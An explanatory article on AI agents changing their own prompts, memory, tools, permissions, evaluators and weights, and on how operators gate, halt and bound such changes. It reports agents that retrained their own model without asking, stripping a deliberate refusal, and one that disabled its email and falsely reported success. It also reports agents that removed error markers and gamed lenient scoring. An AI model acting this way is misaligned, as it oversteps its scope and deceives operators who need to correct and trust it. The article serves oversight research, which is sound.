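# Interrupting an AI agent, and referring it to humans, when it proposes to change its own components

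## What does it mean for an AI agent to change its own components?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions in pursuit of a task. Engineers call this software the harness. It holds the model's prompts, memory and tools, and carries out the model's actions. A growing number of agents can rewrite parts of their own harness, and a few research systems also retrain the model. A self-modification is a change that an agent makes, or causes, to a component that shapes its own later behaviour. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and has authority over it. Operators may welcome most self-modifications, but they still need a way to detect unacceptable ones, make the agent stop or ask before they take effect, and confirm that the stop works.

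The idea of a program changing its own components is older than language models. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, and to the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Present-day agents instead try a change, measure the results and keep it if it scores better, so they depend heavily on good measurement.

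Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its software. The agent reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests and submits fixes for engineers to merge. The company is the operator, and it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training) on its own servers. Over several months, the agent proposes to edit a note in its memory, add a tool, raise its spending limit and fine-tune its own model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

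### Model and harness

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering*, and they report that "agent = model + harness" became a common formula in early 2026. The smallest harness they examined is a loop of about 100 lines that calls the model, executes the command the model returns and feeds back the output. Others are thousands of times larger. In all of them, the model only requests an action, and the harness determines what happens to the request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly describes the model as proposing, the harness as mediating and the environment as changing.

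Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, with the same weights, solved 21.5% of hard tasks inside a harness built for those tasks and 6.7% inside a general-purpose one.

Only some of what a coding agent writes modifies the agent itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the program under repair from changes to the agent that repairs it. Fixing a company's billing code changes the product, while saving a rule about how to debug that code changes the agent, provided the agent later uses the rule. The code and the rule may both be text files in neighbouring folders, so file type doesn't distinguish them. Wei and colleagues also exclude routine housekeeping, such as adding lines to a log or shortening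 a long conversation under fixed rules.

### What an agent can change

There is no agreed list of an AI agent's components. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, while Barbaste and colleagues divide it into seven subsystems, and neither list includes the model's weights. The important considerations in judging a change are how much of it a reader can see, how long it lasts and how to reverse it.

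| Component | What a reader can see | How long a change lasts | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | The full text, comparable line by line | Until someone edits the text again | Restore the old text |
| Memory | The notes, but not their pull on later decisions | Across sessions, until an edit or deletion | Delete the note and look for whatever the agent built on it |
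| Skills (stored procedures) and tools (callable operations) | The text or code, but not every effect in combination | As long as the harness keeps them available | Remove them and anything derived from them |
| Harness code | The code, though its effects spread across tasks | Until someone replaces the code | Restore the earlier version, if the recovery process still runs |
| Evaluator (the tests and scoring that judge changes) | The code, while the scores may simply look better | Until restored, and the changes it let through remain | Restore it and re-examine what it let through |
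| Permissions | A rule in a settings file | One action, one session or indefinitely | Revoke the rule; past actions stand |
| Weights | Almost nothing except behaviour | Until someone loads other weights | Load an earlier saved copy, losing every other change since |

Restoring an earlier version of a component is called a rollback, and it is harder than the table suggests. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) ran a small experiment that restored an agent's visible description of itself but not its memory. The description originally called for careful, hedged answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memory under the new text, and then put the original text back. Another model scored how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the edit and the accumulated memory, and 5.4 after the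 restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks and one judge model, so that fraction is unreliable, but the mechanism is easy to believe because the memory from the decisive period was still in place. Zhou and colleagues similarly find that removing harmful skills may recover only part of the lost performance, because later skills have inherited their errors.

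A change to harness code can affect more tasks than a change to a note or a skill. A misleading note affects the tasks that retrieve it, whereas a new rule about when to stop or what to check may affect every task the harness runs. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) points out that a faulty self-modification can disable the process needed for recovery, which is a good reason to run rollback from outside the agent.

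An agent that can edit its evaluator can make any other change look like progress, even without trying to cheat. In an example from *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a new checker raises the pass rate by accepting underspecified solutions. Wei and colleagues therefore let the agent revise its own provisional checks but not the final evaluator, which includes the records that determine the result. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) says grading scripts and logs should be kept in read-only storage outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs.

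Permissions differ from instructions. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the harness enforces the permission rules, and nothing in a prompt changes what they allow. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's approval of file edits lasts until the session ends, but answering "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

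An agent's protected core is the set of components it may never change by itself. It should include the agent's permissions, evaluator and stop mechanism. Claude Code has a similar protection. Anthropic lists protected paths, and the harness never automatically approves writes to them, except in a mode that skips permission prompts and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. Anyone who can switch that mode on can therefore remove the protection. Organisations can disable the mode through centrally managed settings, which, according to Anthropic, user and project settings cannot override.

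Changes to weights are the hardest to assess. Wei and colleagues note that people can compare two versions of a prompt or program directly, but may need controlled experiments to explain why two saved copies of a model behave differently. Tallam writes that a change to the self-description alters the instruction, while a change to the weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction". Weight changes are also the rarest. Of the 108 research methods in Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, 14 mainly change weights, 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools and context, and 43 mainly change the harness and the organisation of work. They found no public documentation of lasting weight updates drawn from a user's own code for any of the commercial products they surveyed up to September 2026.

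### Who made the change, and who allowed it

The same edit can be routine or alarming depending on its source. When a developer retrains the model and ships a new version, the agent has neither made nor caused the change, so the update is not a self-modification, even if the agent then behaves differently. Zhou and colleagues observe that these updates follow the developer's release cycle and rarely result from one user's work. The operator may still have to retest the agent, because its prompts and harness rules were developed around the old model.

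An agent may instead produce a proposal, which describes a self-modification that has not yet taken effect. *Self-Harness* (2026) studies a narrow version, in which a fixed model suggests a bounded edit to the harness that governs its own future behaviour. Zhou and colleagues write the agent's configuration at round t as A(t) = (S, H, θ), where S stands for memory, skills, tools and context, H for the harness and the organisation of work, and θ for the weights. An update mechanism turns experience into a candidate configuration, which becomes A(t+1) if it passes; otherwise A(t+1) = A(t). This leaves room for a gate, a check outside the agent that a proposal must pass before it takes effect. A gate should be fail-closed, meaning that the change does not go through if the check is missing or broken. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, works roughly this way for memory and skills, drafting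 them from past sessions and applying none without the user's approval.

Other changes need no approval at the time because they fall within the approved bounds, which are the self-modifications the operator authorised in advance. Claude Code's automatic memory is an example. Anthropic turns it on by default in local sessions, where the agent writes its own notes in plain text. An index of those notes loads at the start of every later conversation, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the files stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The user can inspect all the notes, but usually after they have taken effect.

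An agent may also make changes that nobody authorised. It might edit a settings file merely because the file was writable, or misread "fix the failing test" as permission to weaken the test. Tallam worries less about a sudden break than about drift, in which many locally reasonable updates add up to behaviour that no one approved. Without a record, an operator would find it hard to tell these cases apart afterwards. Gertler and colleagues propose a record that lists which parts may and may not change, then logs every material change with its old and new values, who or what requested it, the authorisation, how long it applied and any reversal. They conclude from public documentation that Claude Code keeps no dedicated log like this, although its session logs and file histories allow a partial reconstruction. They also note that an agent able to disable an approval could omit that fact from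 a record it writes itself.

### Halting, asking and accepting correction

Halting means stopping all action and remaining in a safe state, which can take preparation. If the coding agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, the company may be worse off than if the agent had finished or never begun. Halting is different from refusing a change, because an agent may keep working after a refusal. When a Claude Code user rejects an action and types a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues. If the user gives no reason, a rejection in the main conversation ends the agent's turn. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* counts it as an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control, so having a stop button doesn't prove that people can halt the agent.

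Escalation means referring a decision to a human and putting the proposed change on hold until they decide. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule does this for a single action by prompting the user before the action runs. Meanwhile, the agent can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, the coding agent could send its request for a new tool to an engineer and keep fixing bugs with the tools it has.

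An interruption comes from outside while the agent is acting, as when an engineer presses stop or a monitoring program cuts the agent off. An agent that learns from experience may also learn from its interruptions. Suppose the coding agent earns credit for each finished repair, and engineers often stop it during daytime releases. Training on that record could push it towards releasing at night, even though no one intended that. Safe interruptibility means that being interrupted does not teach an agent to avoid or seek interruption.

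An agent is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected, changed or shut down by those with authority over it. Corrigibility concerns how the agent behaves, whereas a stop mechanism is part of the system that runs it, and either can exist without the other. A cut-off switch may work on an agent that would have resisted if it could, and a cooperative agent may keep running because a broken harness never delivers the stop command. An agent that edits its own prompts or weights may also change its willingness to be corrected, which the operator was relying on.

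### Four proposals from one coding agent

The coding agent's memory contains the line "Payments tests sometimes fail; report each failure." It proposes to change this to "Payments tests fail at random; rerun until they pass." The edit is one sentence of plain text, and anyone can undo it in seconds. An operator would want to know what evidence supports it, which code it applies to, when it should expire and which other agents will load it. Some of this information is already available in existing products. GitHub Copilot, for instance, attaches sources to the facts it remembers about a repository and checks them against the current code before use. The wording also matters, because the new note reads like a fact about tests but works as an instruction to discount failures, which in practice loosens a check.

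Next, the agent asks to add a tool that reads error reports from the live customer database. Besides reviewing the code, the company would ask what data the tool can reach, whether it can write as well as read, whose credentials it uses, and whether approval covers only this version. The last question matters because a tool can change after someone has vetted it and still be trusted. Wei and colleagues recommend that creating a capability should never confer authority, so the agent could be allowed to write the tool without being given a password for the database.

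The requested increase in the spending limit from $50 to $200 a day would change a single number, but restoring the old limit later would not recover the money spent. Barbaste and colleagues class cost and step limits under safety and permissions, and in the smallest harness they studied, those two limits make up that entire subsystem. The spending limit therefore belongs in the protected core, and the agent can only request a change. The operator would want a reason, an end date and an account of what the current budget bought, and would also want to confirm that the limit is stored where the agent cannot write to it.

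Finally, the agent proposes to fine-tune its model on several months of its own fixes that engineers merged. The operator can learn little about the result from reading the proposal. The operator would also need to know who selected the examples, whether they contain confidential code, how the new model performs on unrelated tasks, and whether the old weights remain available. Knowing that a fix was acceptable doesn't settle what the model should learn from it, which Zhou and colleagues give as one reason why products avoid this kind of fine-tuning.

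The order of the proposals also matters. Gertler and colleagues describe a sequence in which an agent relaxes a test, gives a new tool write access and then disables the approval that governed the tool, though no single step necessarily reveals the full loss of control. In the coding agent's case, the months of work chosen for training may include sessions that ran under the note about rerunning payments tests. If the note was wrong, deleting it before the fine-tuning would mostly solve the problem. After the fine-tuning, the habit may be in the weights, and deleting the note would not remove it.

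## Do agents change themselves without being asked?

The coding agent in the example asked before making each change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes a coding agent that was assigned a routine software repair and ended up retraining and replacing its own model without asking.

### A repair that replaced the model

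Irregular used an open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download, to run both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The two ran as separate instances loaded from the same saved copy of the weights. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model came from Alibaba's Qwen family. This setup is plausible outside a laboratory, because an organisation that hosts its own model may well reuse it for several jobs.

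The application was meant to translate plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. Asked to add a column to a table, for example, it had to return a line of kelp that did so. It scored 0% on the queries that Irregular held back for testing, which is unsurprising because kelp could not have been in any model's training data.

Irregular then told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries. According to TechRadar, the prompt ended, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access," meaning that the agent could run commands on the machine. The prompt did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, the training tools and the weights, and could deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result, although it could have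 changed the software around the model instead, perhaps by adding the rules of kelp to the application's prompt. Both the application and future instances of the coding agent then used the new weights.

The prompt named an outcome and left the method open, and fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model something new. But the complaint was only about the application, and the fine-tuning also changed the coding agent because both ran on the same model. This could happen without the agent wanting to change itself. If the application had run on a separate model, the same steps would have been ordinary maintenance. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering work, while the combination can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised.

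### What made the change more likely

Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and model weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the code repository suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the full update. Irregular's summary gives the direction of these effects but no rates, so it is much better evidence that agents can propose fine-tuning unprompted than of how often they would.

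The agents tended to drop the idea of changing their model when they could repair the application directly, which suggests that they did not favour changing it for its own sake. They seem to have treated the model as one more component that might be broken. That is reassuring about their motives, but it also means that the behaviour could arise in any task whose most obvious solution is to change the model.

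Agents may eventually complete the updates they now only propose. TechRadar reports that Irregular expects agents in real deployments to find and carry out similar workarounds without human help. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with the link between capability and proposing fine-tuning.

### What else the training changed

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the repair. Irregular planted six invented values, including an email address and a home address, in the fine-tuning data. TechRadar reports that the updated model later reproduced three of them without access to the original source.

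In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the coding agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent fine-tuned the model again, which removed the refusal. This change was closer to the request, which was about excessive refusals. But the refusal was deliberate, and the agent removed it from every service and coding agent that used the shared model, so a restriction stored only in the weights gives little protection against an agent that can retrain them.

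Irregular therefore recommends controls on two decisions: whether changing the model is within the scope of the task, and whether the resulting model is fit to use. Permission to train would not settle the second decision, because the full effects of training are hard to predict.

### An agent that disabled its own email

Changing the harness requires much less access than changing the weights. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of agents, both normally and as adversaries. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and could execute shell commands and rewrite their own configuration files.

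In The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password in an email secret, and later demanded that it delete the email. Ash had no tool to do this. After repeated demands, it reset its entire local email client and reported that it had solved the problem. But the email was still in the inbox on the provider's server, and Ash had cut off its own access to it.

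This is one incident, and the researcher was pushing hard, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. As in the kelp case, the agent had a goal, lacked an approved way to reach it, and changed one of its own components instead. The false report is an additional problem, and *Agents of Chaos* documents several cases in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An operator relying on Ash's account would not have learned that Ash had changed its own tools, or that the change had failed to delete anything.

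### Editing weights on request

The agent in the kelp experiment used ordinary training tools. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could improve itself without them, by editing its weights directly. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights, their graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace that blocked training operations and network access. Each model could run itself up to 20 times per session to examine itself or try out edits. The instructions asked for an edit that reduced a visible failure without lowering accuracy, or for no edit if none worked. Because the researchers requested the change, the study is evidence that models can edit their own weights, but not that they would do so unasked.

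The visible failure was that the models often didn't finish their answers. In one session, the largest model, with 27 billion weights (27B), hit the length limit on 80.5% of its practice answers, although 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, for 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u. It then edited two matrices in an early layer, changing each matrix W as follows:

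W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This removes 5% of what the matrix contributes along that direction. Accuracy on 490 problems the model had never seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The model did better in a later set of sessions, in which the researchers' software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit it. Of the eight such sessions Fan and colleagues report, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted one in three. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to one type of setting throughout the model, after which fewer answers were cut off for length. Another gained 4.0 points. The third gained 0.5 points, which The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes was not statistically significant. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains cannot be added together.

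The smaller models did badly. The 2B model made no edit, and most of its code failed to run. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. Its accuracy fell to zero in its own tests, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Four models from one family, with few sessions each, are weak evidence for a general rule about size, but they do show that it is dangerous to give access to the weights to a model that cannot judge its own changes.

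Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a November 2026 blog post by Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed a known bug in a much smaller model by adjusting that model's weights. The bug was endless repetition, much like the failure that the 27B model reduced in itself. After the fix, the small model's score on a maths test rose about sixfold. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thought Astra could probably make the fix only because its training had included earlier experiments by people. Neither result shows that a model can make broad improvements to its own weights by hand.

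An operator still can't rely on removing training software to keep an agent from changing its weights if the agent can write to the files that hold them. Removing the training tools would have made the kelp agent less likely to propose fine-tuning, but the 27B model needed only to read and write its weights and run the result. Its most successful sessions each took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

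Fan and colleagues want people to evaluate every new version that a model makes of itself, for safety as well as performance, and to confirm it before use. As The Rio Times observes, their own paper measures accuracy and whether the model finishes its answers. Those measurements probably would not have shown that a model had stopped refusing something it used to refuse, as happened in Irregular's experiment.

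### Systems built to rewrite themselves

Other researchers build agents whose task is to change themselves. The influential Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, has it write a modified version of its own code, tests that version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. Because the archive keeps many versions, a later improvement can build on a version that was not the best at the time. The agents modify only their harness, and the underlying model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the system raised its score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

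Most changes of this kind are mundane. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), on the blog tianpan.co, describes a similar system, SICA, that replaced a tool for overwriting whole files with one that edits only the lines that differ. The blog also reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, while improving from 20% to 50% on a coding test, removed markers that its developers used to detect its errors. The developers had asked for self-modification, but not for this change. A blog is a weak source, but the incident is a plausible example of an agent weakening its own evaluator.

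The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the step, written by its developers, that examines past results and tells the agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The researchers give the meta agent the location of its code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and tell it to modify any part of the code.

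They compared this system with a version in which the original meta agent made all the changes. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting agent | Fixed meta agent | Editable meta agent | Comparison built by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Writing a reward function to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

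The starting score of zero for paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the starting agent produced answers in the wrong format and some of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. When people customised the older Darwin Gödel Machine for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant. More distinctively, the agents also improved their method of improvement, for instance by adding lasting memory and performance tracking. Meta agents developed on these two tasks then produced better agents for a third, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems.

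Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in a sandbox with human oversight, keeping the underlying model frozen and the evaluation fixed. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing which agent to modify next, to isolate the effect of the hyperagents' own changes rather than to create a protected core. They write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including selection and evaluation, and they report preliminary work on an editable selection rule. That goal conflicts with keeping the evaluator in the protected core, and the missing error markers are a good reason to keep the evaluator there.

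### How far this applies to deployed agents

These cases show that an ordinary task can lead to unrequested self-modification when the agent has enough access, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial use. Irregular gave the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, whereas many coding agents call a model on the developer's servers and cannot write to its weights. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found no documented weight updates from users' own code in commercial products. For most operators, the more immediate risk is probably an unrequested change to memory, tools or settings.

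Self-modification is nevertheless becoming more common in real work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, 2026) surveys a field that is moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. The Chinese company MiniMax says its M2.7 model updated its own knowledge stores and built new capabilities in its agent infrastructure during development, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. MiniMax says the model handles 30 to 50% of one research team's workflow, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The company assigned the model this work, so the account is not evidence that agents change themselves without being asked, and it leaves unclear who decides which decisions are critical.

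Unrequested changes may also go unnoticed. An agent's final message can be wrong, as Ash's was, and an operator has few records to count if the product doesn't keep a dedicated log of self-modifications. The absence of public reports is therefore weak evidence that such changes are rare.

An operator can at least check what its own agent is able to change. If the coding agent in the running example can write to the folder that holds its weights and restart the service, it could fine-tune itself without the permission it asked for, and the next agent may not ask.

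## How does a system decide that a proposed change is out of bounds?

An operator who controls what an agent can write to still has to decide which changes to allow. If the approved bounds are only "improve yourself, but stay safe", whoever interprets them makes that decision, and that may be the agent. Software can enforce the bounds only if they depend on something it can check. They could depend on the component the change touches, the authority the agent would gain, how easily the operator could undo the change, or the change's measured effect.

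### Which component does it touch?

Under the simplest rule, the operator lists the files the agent may change, and a change to any other file is out of bounds. The system can check a proposal against the list before the change runs, without judging what the change is for.

The list can also have different rules for different kinds of component. Wei and colleagues separate text that the model interprets, such as instructions and memory, from code that the machine executes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates what an agent knows from what it can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human review before a new skill enters the permanent library, and treats changes to weights as out of scope for current production systems.

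A file list restricts edits by location, which is a poor guide to what the edited text does. The coding agent's note about rerunning payments tests would go in the memory folder, which many operators would leave open. But the note changes which test failures count, much as an edit to the test runner would, and the list would forbid that edit. So a list can protect components with a fixed location, such as a permissions file, but it is poor at catching text elsewhere that has the same effect.

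### What authority would the agent gain?

Another approach is to compare what the agent could read, do and spend before and after the change. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes keeping these limits in a ledger outside the agent. A modified agent runs in quarantine and cannot put itself into service, though its own report may count as evidence. Once it is in service, a separate program checks the effects and cost of each protected action against the ledger before the action goes through.

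With this design, the operator doesn't have to understand a rewrite to know that it cannot raise the spending limit. But the design only enforces limits that somebody has written down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* argues that an agent cannot exceed its original scope if it writes skills using only tools it already has approval for. That is true of each permission separately, but less clearly true of permissions used together. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records to debug a fault and also to post to a public bug tracker. It could then write a skill that copies text from the records to the tracker without needing any new permission.

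The authority rule also misses changes that make an agent less careful with the permissions it already has. After fine-tuning, the coding agent would have the same passwords but might use them differently.

### Can the operator undo it?

Mistakes cost less when the operator can reverse them, so an operator might accept reversible changes and question the others. Tallam gives a rough formula for how much oversight a component needs:

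g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the component changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how reversible it is, and o is how easily people can observe it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, weights score 0.90, memory 0.61, and the agent's description of itself 0.02.

That last score fits badly with Tallam's own experiment, in which most of the behavioural shift remained after the text was restored because the agent had built up memories in the meantime. Reversibility therefore depends on how soon the operator notices the change, as well as on which component changed.

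Lin and colleagues write that nobody can roll back weight changes precisely, and loading an old copy also loses every good change made since. Effects outside the software are even harder to undo. Wei and colleagues give the example of a robot, where restoring the old code changes its future movements but doesn't repair an injury.

### What is its measured effect?

The remaining option is to test the change. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures. A gate outside the agent then replayed earlier sessions with the new rule in force and scored them from 0 to 1. To pass this test, a rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one or more of the failed sessions, without lowering any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

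Across 16 runs, the gate rejected 383 proposals on replay evidence. Of these, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only for the intended improvement would have accepted all 211. The other three sorting rules would probably have accepted them too, because each proposal was a piece of text in a permitted place, gave no new authority, and was easy to delete.

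Some of the 211 may be noise, since agents behave differently from run to run and each round replayed at most five sessions. The gate also can't detect damage to anything it doesn't replay or score. Its scores covered task performance, so a rule that led the agent to expose private data could pass if the agent still completed its tasks. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the related concern that a self-edit could preserve performance while making later correction less effective.

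Measuring a change also means running it before deciding on it. That is fine for a memory note, but if the change is a tool that reads customer data, the company would want to test it on a database of made-up customers.

### The four proposals under each rule

Suppose the company lets its coding agent change only its own memory and tool code. The rules then sort the agent's four proposals as follows.

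| Proposal | Component | Authority | Reversibility | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note: rerun payments tests until they pass | In bounds: memory is open | In bounds: no new permission | In bounds: one line to restore | In bounds: more tests pass |
| Tool that reads the live customer database | In bounds: tool code is open | Out: new access to data | Out: nobody can undo a leak | In bounds: repairs get faster |
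| Spending limit from $50 to $200 a day | Out: protected core | Out: more money | Out: spent money is gone | Depends on whether the test counts cost |
| Fine-tuning on merged fixes | Out: weights are closed | In bounds: same permissions | In bounds if the old weights remain | Unknown until someone trains and tests a copy |

The rules' results differ most for the database tool and the fine-tuning. For the database tool, the component rule checks where the code goes but not what it can reach. The authority rule checks only whether the agent gains permissions, so it doesn't flag the fine-tuning, even though that may change the agent's behaviour everywhere. It therefore makes sense to treat a proposal as out of bounds if any one rule flags it, though this means more reviews.

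That still wouldn't stop the memory note, which passes all four rules and may be the proposal most likely to do harm unnoticed. The company could define the evaluator by its function, so that the protected core includes anything that determines which failures count, wherever it is stored. But a person or another model would then have to read each note and judge what it does, and a file list was attractive mainly because it avoided that judgement. Alternatively, the company could add a test case in which a real bug makes a payments test fail only occasionally. An agent following the new note would rerun the test, miss the bug and score worse, but someone would have to anticipate the problem to add such a case.

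### Suspiciously large gains in the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent from October 2026 that combines a file list with measurement. Ganesan, an independent researcher, divides the system into a genome, which the agent may change, and a kernel, which it may not. The genome holds prompts, tools, skills, learned advice and the procedure for proposing changes. The kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the gate. Ganesan drew the line so that the agent may edit whatever it has a legitimate reason to change, but nothing that would let it change its own grade.

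The gate checks the files first. A proposal may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and the gate rejects it before any scoring if a single byte of a kernel-owned file differs. The gate then tests the new version on two sets of tasks and rejects it if its score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.

If the score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the change for human review instead of activating it. This is a sensible precaution because a sudden jump may mean the agent has found a flaw in the scoring.

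Ganesan had reason to expect such flaws, because agents exploited lenient scoring four times in the system's research work, usually within one iteration. When asked to build the smallest network that could add ten-digit numbers, they claimed to have cut it from five parameters to one, but they had only rewritten the other four as constants in the code. In a search of telescope data, the scoring program accepted dips in starlight of 500 to 1,200%, although a star cannot dim by more than 100%. When Ganesan re-scored that set of claims with a stricter program, their score on the hidden data fell from 77.5 to 21.75.

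Ganesan admits that two of the verifiers, the programs that check answers, were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. Keeping the verifiers in the kernel prevented the agents from editing them but didn't ensure that they were correct.

There is much less evidence about how the gate handles self-modification. It has evaluated only one change that the system derived for itself, which consisted of four pieces of advice based on earlier runs. The new version scored 0.944 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the old version, and tied on the other. It cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. The rule about suspicious gains could not have applied, because a score of 0.927 out of 1 cannot rise by 0.3. The rule would also miss an exploit that raised the score by 0.29, or several smaller ones in succession.

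### Bounds that move with the agent's record

The bounds in the Infinity Machine stay fixed unless the operator changes them. *ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a commercial platform whose bounds depend on its record. The platform, also called ARYA, combines many small, specialised models and can modify its own architecture and code. Dobrin and Chmiel are describing their own company's product, as chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs. Their figures also need some caution, because they say in one place that the platform is in production in three industries and in another that it is in seven.

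ARYA's core safety logic sits in immutable modules, which the system cannot modify. Outside them, the limits on self-improvement widen as the system builds up a good record and contract after incidents. Proposals also go through five validation stages before they take effect. Six autonomy levels set out what people do:

| Level | What the system does | Human's role |
|---|---|---|
| A1: manual | Nothing by itself; people carry out every action | Operator |
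| A2: propose only | Proposes; a person approves and carries out the action | Decision-maker |
| A3: human approval | Proposes, then acts once a person approves | Approver |
| A4: automatic with notice | Acts by itself and notifies a person | Monitor |
| A5: fully automatic | Acts by itself within constraints | Supervisor |
| A6: open-ended self-improvement | Modifies itself, subject to formal verification (mathematical proof that set properties hold) | Auditor |

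The biggest step is from A3 to A4, because A4 is the first level at which the system can act before a person decides. Dobrin and Chmiel say that safety-critical operations need an operator's approval even at A6. But the levels don't determine which proposals belong at each level. The company in the running example might reasonably allow most memory notes at A4 and keep changes to the spending limit at A2, and it would need the sorting rules to tell them apart.

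Widening the bounds as an agent builds a good record is appealing, and it resembles how companies give new employees more access over time. But Dobrin and Chmiel give no thresholds, so it is unclear how many successful changes widen the bounds, by how much, or what counts as an incident. A record of easy changes is also weak evidence about hard ones. Even if the coding agent has written a hundred harmless notes, that is little reason to let it retrain its model. Failures that nobody detects also count towards the good record. Keeping a separate record for each kind of change would help prevent easy changes from counting as evidence about hard ones, but it wouldn't help with undetected failures.

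In a later test, reported in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026), a program designed to escape its controls attempted 1,000 self-modifications. The safety kernel, a separate process that authorises changes, refused all 704 attempts to modify the safety-critical core, which includes the policy and the autonomy levels. It allowed the other 296, which were benign changes to other modules. This is decent evidence that the kernel enforced its list of protected components, although the company ran the test itself. The test doesn't show whether the list was right, and Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the kernel has no formal policy yet for which self-modifications to permit.

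### Changes that the rules sort badly

Several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. Wei and colleagues show that if each of n changes may worsen performance on earlier tasks by some allowance, the total loss can be as large as the sum of the allowances:

total loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

If each change may lower a score by up to 0.05, ten changes could lower it by 0.5 without any of them breaking the rule. Tayebati and colleagues therefore also test all the active rules together against every stored case, which catches a gradual decline if it shows up in at least one of those cases. A plugin that works correctly by itself may also alter data that other components rely on, so Wei and colleagues recommend testing the whole combination before accepting it.

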